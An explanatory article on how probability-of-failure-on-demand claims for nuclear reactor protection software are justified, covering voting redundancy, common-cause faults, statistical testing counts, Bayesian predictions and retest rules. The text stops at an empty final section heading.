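# Quantitative reliability claims for nuclear protection software and their limits

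## Reactor protection systems and the probability of failure on demand

A reactor protection system is the equipment in a nuclear power plant that detects a dangerous condition and shuts the reactor down, or operates the pumps and valves that keep it safe. Older systems used relays and analogue electronics. In many newer plants, and in older plants that have replaced their equipment, software does much of this work. Before a plant may operate, its owner has to present a safety case, which gives the argument and evidence that the plant is safe enough. The safety case normally includes a number for how often the protection system may fail when the plant needs it, called the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Claims for software-based systems typically lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

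Numbers of that size are hard to support with evidence, partly because of how protection systems work and how differently hardware and software fail.

### From sensor to shutdown

A training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Reactor Protection System* (2008), describes a design with four separate channels. Each channel has its own sensors for quantities such as reactor power, coolant pressure, coolant flow and the water level in the steam generators. A comparator in each channel checks each measurement against a limit called the set point. When the same quantity reaches its set point in at least two channels, the logic opens a set of circuit breakers. This cuts power to the magnetic drives that hold up the control rods, so the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. This shutdown is called a reactor trip, or scram. Because the logic acts by removing power,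 a loss of electricity to the protection system also trips the reactor.

The protection system has to be automatic because there is little time to act. If the control rods stay up after the plant has lost its normal means of cooling, the core keeps producing full power while the rest of the plant may be removing only about 5% of it. According to the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, coolant pressure passes the accepted stress limit after 47 to 100 seconds if nobody acts, depending on the reactor's manufacturer. NRC staff held that a safety argument should not rely on operators during the first ten minutes.

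The two-out-of-four voting rule is a compromise between the risk of failing to trip when necessary and the risk of tripping unnecessarily. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of having failed when a demand occurs, and that the channels fail independently.

- One channel alone fails to trip the reactor 1 time in 100.
- With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, both must be dead, which happens 1 time in 10,000. But a false signal in either channel now shuts the plant down for nothing.
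- With three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the system fails if any two are dead, about 3 times in 10,000. A single bad channel can neither block a trip nor cause one. The weakness shows during testing, when technicians put one channel into its tripped state and leave the plant one false signal away from a shutdown.
- With four channels and a two-out-of-four vote, three must be dead. If p is the chance that one channel is dead, the chance of this is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 4 in a million. Technicians can also bypass one channel for maintenance and still have a two-out-of-three system.

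So four rather ordinary channels seem to make an extraordinarily reliable system.

### Why copies of a program fail together

That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Suppose one channel failure in every hundred is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables all four channels at once. This adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the chance of failure, and that addition alone is 25 times the figure that the voting arithmetic gave.

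Hardware can also fail from a common cause. NRC's *Issue 75* records that the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to trip automatically on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February because both of its trip breakers stayed closed. Operators tripped it by hand each time. Both breakers had worn excessively because staff had maintained their relays improperly.

Most failures of simple hardware are random. Parts wear, corrode or break at different times, so redundancy works well against these failures. Engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of similar parts, and replacing a broken part restores the system. Software does not wear out. It fails because of a *fault*, a defect in its design or code that has usually been there from the start. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that results when particular inputs reach the fault, and the set of inputs on which a fault causes failure is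 its *failure region*. A program that fails on an input will fail every time it receives that input with the same timing and stored data, until somebody corrects the fault.

Running the same program in all four channels removes most of the benefit of redundancy. The channels contain the same faults, and a plant condition inside the failure region for one copy is likely to be inside it for all. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide used by inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), accepts that simple redundancy brings a limited improvement for software. The channels have separate sensors and need not run in step, so their inputs can differ slightly. But the improvement is hard to prove. If a failure region covers 1 demand in 1,000, the cautious assumption is that all four copies fail together on 1 demand in 1,000.

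A real case occurred at Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant in Florida, in the equipment that starts emergency pumps rather than in the reactor trip itself. The plant's four sequencers, which start this equipment in the right order, all had the same software logic defect. Their self-test was supposed to give way to a real emergency signal, but under some conditions it would not have. The problem emerged during a plant test on 3 November 1994, according to the event report on file with the NRC. Consultants then reviewed the software and found another error, of minimal safety significance. Adding more identical sequencers would not have protected against either error.

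With software, one success also implies less about the next than it does with most hardware. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear safety authorities, gives the example of a bridge that has carried 10 tonnes and so will very probably carry 8. A program that has handled one input correctly may still fail on a very similar one, because software has no general equivalent of a lighter load. Correcting a software fault also changes the design and may introduce a new fault, so often the only safe course is to assess the corrected program as if it were new.

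Modern microprocessors are complex enough to have design faults, so software and hardware cannot be cleanly separated. Littlewood and colleagues consider the important distinction to be between failures with random physical causes and failures that come from design. ONR accordingly treats chips programmed with a hardware description language in the same way as software.

### What the pfd measures

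A *demand* is an event in the plant to which the protection system must respond, such as a loss of coolant flow. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails to respond correctly to a randomly occurring demand. It suits equipment that acts only occasionally. For a control system that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour or per year instead.

The word "random" in that definition refers to demands as they occur in real use. Their relative frequencies make up the *operational profile*. If p(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, then for the software

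pfd = Σ p(x), summed over every demand x that lies in a failure region.

The pfd therefore depends on both the program and how it is used. A fault that causes failure only when a steam pipe breaks at low power contributes 2 in 10,000 to the pfd in a plant where 1 demand in 5,000 is of this kind. In a plant where such demands are ten times rarer, the same fault in the same program contributes 2 in 100,000. For the same reason, the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to the pfd, since one fault with a large failure region can contribute more to it than fifty with tiny ones.

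Measuring a pfd by testing also requires a *test oracle*, a means of deciding whether the system's response to each test was correct. This can be difficult for a protection system because the right response can depend on how several measurements change over time.

The pfd does not count needless trips, for which designers set a separate target. It also measures failure against the specification, which is taken as given. Littlewood and colleagues separate reliability, which is doing what the specification requires, from safety, which is a property of the whole plant. If the specification omits a dangerous condition, a system can meet it in full and still leave the plant unprotected. They give the example of household fuses. A fuse fails perhaps once in a million years or less, but people fit the wrong fuse, or a piece of copper wire, about once in a thousand years of use, so a more reliable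 fuse would make almost no difference to safety.

Nobody knows a pfd exactly, so a claim needs a *confidence level*, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. When the evidence is a run of tests without failure, 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000 means that if the true pfd were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a run that long would have exposed a failure at least 99 times in 100. Assessors who use Bayesian methods instead mean a 99% probability that the pfd is below the bound. ONR expects 95 to 99% confidence when an operator justifies a safety system. A *best estimate* is a figure at about 50% confidence. The same test results give a much lower pfd as a best estimate than as a high-confidence bound, so a pfd stated without its confidence level is easy to misread.

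Engineers outside the nuclear industry, and to some extent inside it, sort required pfds into the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The bands below, which the testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces from the standard, are for systems that act on demand.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand |
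|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one, so a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 belongs to SIL 3. ONR nevertheless wants SIL 4 methods to support a claim of that size. A SIL is a target with a set of recommended methods for reaching it, but following those methods does not measure the resulting pfd.

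### From pfd to accident frequency

Take a plant in which a demand arises once a year on average, with a protection system whose pfd is 1 in 10,000. The frequency of unprotected events is the product of the two:

1 demand per year × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000 per year,

or one unprotected event in 10,000 years on average. The average says nothing about when the event comes, and the first demand is as likely to be the unlucky one as any other. The next table shows how the result moves with the pfd, and adds the chance of at least one unprotected event during 40 years of operation.

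| pfd | Average interval between unprotected events | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.04% |

The frequency of failures to trip depends as much on the demand rate as on the pfd. According to the NRC, US reactors averaged about 4 automatic trips a year in 1983 and about 0.5 a year from 1997. After the Salem failures, NRC staff estimated that a reactor of that make would fail to trip in 2 of every 10,000 demands. This gives one failure to trip in 1,250 years of reactor operation at 4 demands a year, and one in 10,000 years at 0.5 demands a year, with no improvement in the protection system.

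An unprotected event need not become an accident, because other equipment or the operators may still bring the plant under control. A *probabilistic safety analysis* (PSA) is a model that does this multiplication for every sequence of events the analysts can identify. For a failure to trip, it multiplies the frequency of demands by the pfd and then by the chance that the remaining measures fail. The NRC's staff set a goal of no more than 1 severe event of this kind in 100,000 reactor-years. On the figures above, meeting that goal would require the remaining measures to fail at most 1 time in 10 at the later demand rate and 1 time in 80 at the earlier one.

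A PSA can also show how heavily a plant relies on its protection system. According to the NRC manual, failures to trip accounted for 33% of the estimated frequency of core melt in the analysis for Calvert Cliffs, a plant in Maryland. Assuming that the protection system never worked raised the estimate by a factor of 11,539. Together, these figures imply that the model used a pfd of about 3 in 100,000. Such estimates are uncertain. The bounds in the NRC review range from 1.8 to 57 in a million, a factor of about thirty, and they are for complete systems, including breakers, rather than for software alone.

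The pfd matters in licensing because the plant's calculated risk depends directly on it, and an optimistic figure can make an inadequate design look acceptable. The operator has to claim a pfd and defend it, and the regulator judges whether the evidence is good enough. ONR currently accepts no claim better than 1 in 10,000 for a single computer-based safety system. The risk analyst usually puts a best estimate into the PSA, which may be lower than the pfd the operator has to justify to the regulator for the same equipment.

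## Whether software failures can be treated as random

Some engineers deny that software can have a pfd, because a pfd is a probability. They start from the undisputed fact that a program always does the same thing when it has the same inputs, timing and stored data, because each instruction changes the computer's memory in a defined way. The program's response to each possible input is either right or wrong, and has been since the programmers finished it.

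One view is that a failure probability for software is a category mistake. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Tudor (2015) held that software either works in its context of use or does not, and that any apparent randomness comes from the world around the program. Daniels and Tudor (2022) wrote in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper in the journal of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, that the only figure to offer for a program's reliability is 1 or 0. A probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 would then describe no property of the program, yet risk analysts would multiply it with the figures for valves and relays as if it did. Tudor also complained that demands for such figures cost industry and taxpayers money and had held back the UK nuclear sector.

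### From fixed behaviour to a probability

Deterministic behaviour can still be unpredictable. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) uses the throw of a die as an example. The die's height, speed and spin at release, together with the air currents, determine which face lands uppermost, so somebody with a video of the release and a good enough computer could work out the result. Gamblers do not know how these conditions vary from throw to throw, so they do well to give each face a one in six chance, even though the die itself need not be random.

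The variation in a protection system's inputs comes from the plant. Let x be a demand, the whole pattern of measurements that reaches the system during an event. Let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it responds correctly. F is fixed unless the program changes, and this is the only determinism in the critics' argument. The demands with F(x) = 1 make up the failure regions.

Nobody can predict the plant's next demand, X. Because X is random, F(X) is random too, and the pfd is the probability that F(X) = 1, which equals the sum over failure regions given earlier. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) make essentially this argument in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Engineers often contrast "random" hardware failures with "systematic" software failures, a contrast that Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers very misleading.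 The word "systematic" correctly describes how a fault produces a failure once the right input arrives, but not when that input will arrive.

Suppose a program has two faults. Fault A makes it miss a trip when coolant pressure falls unusually fast, and such demands make up 6 in every 100,000. Fault B makes it miss a trip when a pump stops while a certain sensor reads off the scale, which happens in 3 demands in 100,000. In 1 demand in 100,000 both conditions occur. That demand lies in both failure regions and must count only once, so

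pfd = (6 + 3 − 1) / 100,000 = 8 in 100,000.

This program fails every time a demand falls in either region, yet it meets a target of 1 in 10,000. The first failure comes after an average of 1/pfd, or 12,500, demands. Repairing fault A perfectly would lower the pfd to 3 in 100,000. The reduction is 5 in 100,000 rather than 6 because fault B would still cause failures on the demands that the two faults share.

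A program either works or does not, but programs that do not work differ greatly in how often they fail. One may fail on 8 demands in 100,000 and another on every tenth demand. Tudor is right that the randomness comes from outside the program, which is why a pfd holds only for a particular operational profile, but this does not make the pfd meaningless.

### Which demand comes next, and which faults exist

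Someone who knew both failure regions in that example would know the pfd exactly but could not predict when the next failure would come. Real assessors do not know the regions, so they are also unsure of the pfd. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) separates these two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the pfd resembles a game that Ladkin and colleagues describe, in which people guess how many orange sweets a jar contains. The number is already fixed, but it still makes sense to ask how likely a guess is to be right.

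New evidence affects the two kinds of uncertainty differently. For example, one program may have a pfd known to be exactly 1 in 10,000. For a second program, the assessor may believe there is a 90% chance of no faults and a 10% chance of a fault that causes failure on 1 demand in 1,000. Both programs have the same chance of failing on the next demand.

| | pfd known to be 1 in 10,000 | 90% chance of no faults, 10% chance of a pfd of 1 in 1,000 |
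|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the next demand | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of failure on the next demand, after 1,000 successes | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 25,000 |

A run of successes makes the fault less likely in the second program but changes nothing for the first. Testing can reduce uncertainty about which faults exist, but it can never show which demand the plant will produce next. The pfd expresses the uncertainty about demands, and the confidence level expresses the uncertainty about the pfd. An answer of "1 or 0" addresses only whether the program has a fault, which the assessor rarely knows.

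### The Bernoulli and Poisson models

To derive a bound on the pfd from a record of successes, assessors need a model of how failures arise over a series of demands. The usual one is the Bernoulli process, which Jacob Bernoulli explained with an urn of coloured balls. Ladkin (2017), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, builds such an urn for a program. Each ball stands for one run and carries the number of the input. It is white if the program succeeds on that input and black if it fails. All balls with the same number have the same colour, because the program is deterministic. A trial consists of drawing a ball at random, noting its colour, putting it back and stirring.

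A series of demands forms a Bernoulli process under these conditions:

- Each trial has a defined start and ends in either success or failure.
- The probability of failure, p, is the same in every trial.
- The result of one trial does not affect the chance of failure in any other.

If each demand fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of n demands in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Assessors use this formula to work out how many tests a claim needs. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a claim about future use also requires that the past demands have the same distribution as the future ones, and that every failure was detected, including any that another failure masked.

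For continuous operation, the appropriate model is the Poisson process, which has a failure rate per hour, λ, in place of p. The chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. If λ is 1 in 10,000 per hour, a system has about a 90% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, however long it has already run, a property called memorylessness. The Bernoulli process approaches the Poisson process as trials become very frequent and failure in each becomes very unlikely. The Poisson process therefore suits digital controllers, which typically sample their inputs hundreds of times a second.

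Much software does not fit the Poisson model. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) considers an operating system and suggests treating each run, from start-up to shutdown, as one Bernoulli trial. Everything the system receives during a run then counts as a single enormous input, which will probably never recur. Ladkin concludes that the method is nearly infeasible here, because future inputs would have to match those in the record exactly.

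Requiring future inputs to repeat past ones seems too strict. Both have to come from the same distribution, but they need not be the same inputs. If every ball in an urn had a different number, a random sample would still show what proportion were black, even if nobody drew the same ball twice. This matters for protection systems, whose demands hardly ever repeat exactly. For an operating system with many uses, though, even the weaker condition would be very hard to establish.

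### What breaks the conditions

The model fails for a system when a violation of its assumptions leaves no single value of p to estimate, but other violations only weaken the evidence about p.

If a program retains internal state between runs, its probability of failure can change from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor accept that each run either succeeds or fails, but dispute the assumption that p is constant. They imagine a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The program succeeds 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program always gives a wrong output. An assessor using the Bernoulli model would be most confident in the program just before it failed.

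Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, a reply in the same journal, accepts the example but denies that it counts against the model, arguing that the runs were never Bernoulli trials, because each used a number left over from the one before. The problem disappears if every trial starts from the same known state. Ladkin and Littlewood believe that many nuclear protection systems meet this condition. These systems gather measurements over a period shorter than the interval between demands, and return to their initial state after acting. They can still store data within a single demand. For example, a system that trips on a rapid temperature rise has to store earlier readings, but the whole series of readings can count as one input.

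This reply succeeds in principle but leaves a practical difficulty. Protection software may run for months between demands, and a test that restarts it before each simulated demand cannot reveal a fault that takes months to develop. Daniels and Tudor similarly deny that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference, which is correct if every trial begins from a reset, but Daniels and Tudor are right about software that accumulates state between demands. The sequencers at Turkey Point had a related weakness, since their self-test would have blocked a real emergency signal under some conditions. An assessor can count the stored state as part of the demand, but must then sample the states as well as the plant events. Alternatively, the assessor can prove that nothing stored between demands can affect the response.

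A single p also no longer applies after the software is changed, because the change replaces the balls in the urn. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One has never failed, while the other has failed ten times and engineers have corrected the fault each time. Neither has a known fault now, but only the first record justifies confidence in the next 10,000 hours. A bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, so Littlewood recommends counting only the failure-free operation since the last change.

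Clustered demands are a less serious problem. A plant with a sticking valve may produce nearly the same demand several times before anyone finds the fault, and if the first demand lies in a failure region, the others probably do too. Suppose demands arrive in bursts of five near copies. The long-run proportion of failures is still the pfd, but 50,000 successes provide only about as much evidence as 10,000 independent ones. An assessor who overlooked the bursts would claim a pfd five times too low. Testers can avoid this by drawing each simulated demand separately, and some cautious Bayesian bounds allow for doubt about independence.

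Hidden inputs are harder to guard against. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program and that the operating record includes no future dates, so it gives no grounds for confidence about them. The answer is sound, but it helps only an assessor who knows that the date is an input. Ladkin also recounts an experiment in which a ship's radar stopped working when satellite navigation (GPS) signals were jammed. The manufacturer had believed that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on it for timing.

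A long record without failures does not reveal such a dependence. The assessor has to rule it out by analysing the design, which is more practical for a simple protection system than for a general-purpose computer. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant probability of success might be a fair assumption for a software interlock (a device that blocks unsafe actions) with no stored state. Their objections therefore limit the model to systems that meet its conditions, which a well-designed protection system is more likely to meet than most software.

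Faults tend to cluster in a few components of a program, and Daniels and Tudor also doubt that existing models can allow for this. Clustering does not affect the pfd of a program that stays the same, but it matters when judging how many faults remain after finding one.

### What standards and regulators accept

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires stricter development procedures where a failure would have worse consequences, but it does not allow developers to convert the resulting software level into a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by reporting that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software written under DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

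This is a strong record, but arguing from it is itself statistical because it infers future safety from the frequency of past failures. The record also supports a set of methods in general and gives no figure for a particular new program. In the message Tudor was replying to, Littlewood suggested another reason for aviation's position. The usual target for flight-critical software is about one failure in a billion hours, and testing before certification probably cannot confirm anything close to that. The targets for reactor protection are far less demanding, so this reason for refusing to measure is much weaker there.

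IEC 61508 contains elements of both views. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that when a safety function with a SIL depends on software, the software inherits a numerical target too. But the standard classes software failures as systematic and does not require developers to demonstrate that the software meets its share of the target. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases where anyone had adequately demonstrated this.

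An annex to the standard gives the number of failure-free demands that existing software with a history of use needs for each SIL. It explains the necessary conditions so sparsely that some developers just look up their total number of failure-free demands and claim the corresponding level. Both sides of the dispute reject this practice, and Ladkin acknowledges that Daniels and Tudor are right about it.

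The nuclear industry also has no consensus on how to measure software reliability, or even on whether the concept makes sense, according to consultants who reviewed the field for ONR in 2022. Eleven regulators and technical organisations have nevertheless agreed a common position in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They accept that nobody can measure the reliability of a computer-based system precisely, and that most estimates rest on expert judgement about operating experience and engineering practice. Most members still recommend statistical testing where practicable. For the results to be valid, the tests must reflect real operating conditions and be independent of one another, and the test oracle must detect every failure.

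## How many failure-free tests a reliability claim needs

For a system that meets those conditions, a short calculation gives the number of tests a claim needs. The tests must be *statistical tests*, in which testers draw simulated demands at random from the operational profile and check the system's response to each.

### From a run of successes to a bound

Suppose an operator wants to claim that the pfd is below p. If the true pfd were exactly p, the chance of N successes in a row would be (1 − p)ᴺ, and for a worse pfd it would be smaller still. The operator therefore makes the run long enough that an inadequate system would get through it with a probability of at most α, where α is 0.01 for 99% confidence and 0.05 for 95%. The condition is (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α, and taking logarithms gives

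N ≥ ln(1/α) / [−ln(1 − p)] ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small. Since ln(1/α) is about 4.6 at 99% confidence, a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 4.6 × 10,000 tests. The multiplier falls to 3.0 at 95% confidence and 0.69 at 50%. The exact formula gives these numbers of tests, all without failure:

| Claimed pfd | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
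|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

ONR's guide for inspectors gives about 46,000 tests for a pfd claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence and about 7,000 at 50%, which agrees with the table. A tenfold lower pfd requires ten times as many tests, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more. An operator whose system passes 46,050 tests without a failure can claim a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, 6.5 in 100,000 at 95%, or 1.5 in 100,000 as a best estimate.

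A system has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One with a true pfd of 1 in 20,000 fails half as often as a claim of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 10% chance of completing 46,050 tests without failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its pfd would have to be about 1 in 440,000.

An imperfect test oracle raises the number of tests needed. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency's suppliers, corrects for an oracle that catches only a fraction O of failures by replacing p with O × p. If the oracle catches 90% of failures, the 46,050 tests become about 51,200. The extra tests help when the oracle misses failures haphazardly. But if the oracle's writers misread the specification in the same way as the programmers, the oracle will pass the resulting failures every time, however many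 tests are run.

### What past successes imply for future demands

A bound on the pfd does not directly tell an operator how likely the system is to get through the next ten years. Bayesian methods can answer that question. The assessor starts with a *prior distribution*, which expresses beliefs about the pfd before testing, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N successes it gives

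P(pfd < p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁺¹,

with an average pfd of 1/(N + 2). As Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out, this needs exactly one test fewer than the classical formula: 4,602 instead of 4,603 for a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99%.

Averaging the chance of n further successes, (1 − p)ⁿ, over the updated beliefs gives a prediction:

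P(no failure in the next n demands) = (N + 1) / (N + n + 1).

After 4,602 successes, the chance of no failure is 99% over the next 46 demands, 90% over the next 500, 82% over the next 1,000 and exactly 50% over the next 4,603. A system that has completed a run of demands without failure therefore has a roughly even chance of completing another run of the same length without failure.

Failure-free testing suits a protection system because testers can subject it to far more demands than it will meet in the plant. If the plant places one demand a year on the system for 40 years, a system that has passed 4,602 tests has a 99.1% chance of handling all 40 without failure, and one that has passed 46,050 has a 99.9% chance. A control system that works continuously lacks this advantage unless its tests run faster than real time.

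Littlewood and Wright recommend stating requirements as predictions of this kind. They consider it rash to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true pfd just because 99% confidence sounds nearly certain. The other 1% covers every pfd above the bound, however high. If that 1% all lay at a pfd of 1 in 10, it alone would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of failure on the next demand.

The predictions depend on the prior, and the uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. Before any testing, it gives a 99.9% probability to pfds worse than 1 in 1,000, which seems harsh for a simple and carefully built system. The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the demands. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of demand, and the assessor uses a separate uniform prior for each. After 4,600 successes, 460 of each kind, the average pfd is 1 in 462, compared with 1 in 4,602 under a single prior. The test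 results are the same in both cases, but an assessor who uses separate priors assumes that success on one kind of demand is no evidence about the others. Strigini and Littlewood call this assumption usually unrealistic, because different demands exercise some of the same code and the same people wrote all of it. An assessor can choose other priors that express what they know, but then has to justify them.

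### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

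For a continuously running system, the bound on the failure rate λ needs ln(1/α)/λ hours without failure. At 99% confidence a rate of one in a billion hours needs 4.6 billion hours. In years of testing, that comes to:

| Copies on test | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,000 | 342,000 | 525,000 |
| 10 | 7,900 | 34,200 | 52,500 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 34 | 53 |

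In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a failure. In their experience, projects could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

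Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian analysis. An assessor with no other information must see the system run for a billion hours without failure to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another billion. An assessor who starts with more confidence in the system needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that initial belief. In one of their examples, the assessor wants an even chance that the system will survive a million hours, but tests it for only 1,000. To reach that target, the assessor must have given the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test.

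Another possible justification for such a strong starting belief is the past success of a development method. If a method has produced an adequate system in all of n independent projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails to produce an adequate system, even on the generous assumption that it resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof is also a possible justification, but a proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them, but they expected the gain to be modest compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

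Engineers have also hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails on one execution in a million. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of system failure in any hour could be as high as about 1%.

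Testing cannot settle whether the versions fail independently, because the rate of joint failures has to be as low as the target for the whole system, and measuring it takes just as long. For example, each version might fail once in 10,000 hours, and two might fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a history of failures and repairs, did not make the testing time practical either.

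*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back at the argument after twenty years and describes two opposite responses to it. Some practitioners rejected probabilities for design faults, as Tudor later did, and called for better assurance practices instead. Others used the argument to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without a demonstrated failure rate.

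Littlewood and Strigini reject both conclusions. Preferring one set of practices to another still implies a claim about how often accidents will happen. The second conclusion also leaves out an option they raised in 1993, which is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Nuclear plants do this when they add a separate, simpler protection system.

### After a failure

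All of these test counts assume that no test fails. If one does, the supplier has to correct the fault and test again, because a regulator will not license a system with a known fault, whatever the statistics show. The obvious rule is to treat the corrected program as new and require the same number of failure-free tests again. Littlewood and Wright encountered this proposal while discussing a real reactor protection system with its regulator, who considered it cautious because it gives no credit for successes before the failure.

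But the rule also doesn't count the failure itself as evidence. If a program fails on its third test, the developers may be less competent than everyone hoped, or the task may be harder, and either would affect the corrected version too. A supplier could also exploit the rule by resubmitting the program until it passes. A program with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests, so even if the supplier's repairs achieved nothing, it would eventually pass, after 100 attempts on average.

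Littlewood and Wright instead propose stopping rules based on all tests and failures since testing began. The next table gives the total number of tests required, starting from a uniform prior. Littlewood and Wright chose the three requirements so that each needs 4,602 tests if no test fails.

| Failures so far | 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands | 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
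|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

When the requirement is a bound on the pfd, the number of further successes the corrected program needs depends on when the failure occurred. After a failure on test 1,000 it needs 5,635, about a thousand more than a fresh start would require. After a failure on test 4,602 it needs only 2,033. A failure on test 2,033 requires the same number as a fresh start. Restarting the count is therefore too lenient after an earlier failure and stricter than this rule after a later one.

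When the requirement is a prediction, a failure always makes the next run longer than the original. With j failures in N tests, the chance of no failure in the next n demands is roughly [N/(N + n)]ʲ⁺¹. Each failure multiplies this chance by another factor slightly below 1, which takes about 4,600 more tests to offset. Even if the first failure comes on the last test, the corrected program must pass 4,627 more tests. Littlewood and Wright prefer this version because a failed test always counts against the system.

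Both versions depend only on the totals, so testers can group the demands by type for convenience, for instance by running all the pipe breaks together. They then have to finish the whole batch before they consult the table, because the first failure in the grouped order may not be the first in the random order.

The rules treat the pfd as the same before and after a repair, which is a weakness. They are cautious in that they give no credit for removing a fault. Littlewood and Wright defend this because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the pfd, and the contribution may be tiny. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. But the rules also make no allowance for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright concede that this makes the rules too optimistic.

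The danger is greater with the rule that bounds the pfd. After a late failure, that rule could pass a corrected program on 2,033 new successes, which by themselves support a bound of only about 1 in 440 at 99% confidence. With the predictive rule, the run after the last repair is always longer than the original test, so the corrected program would meet the original requirement even if the repair had made all the earlier results worthless.

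### Limits of time and limits of principle

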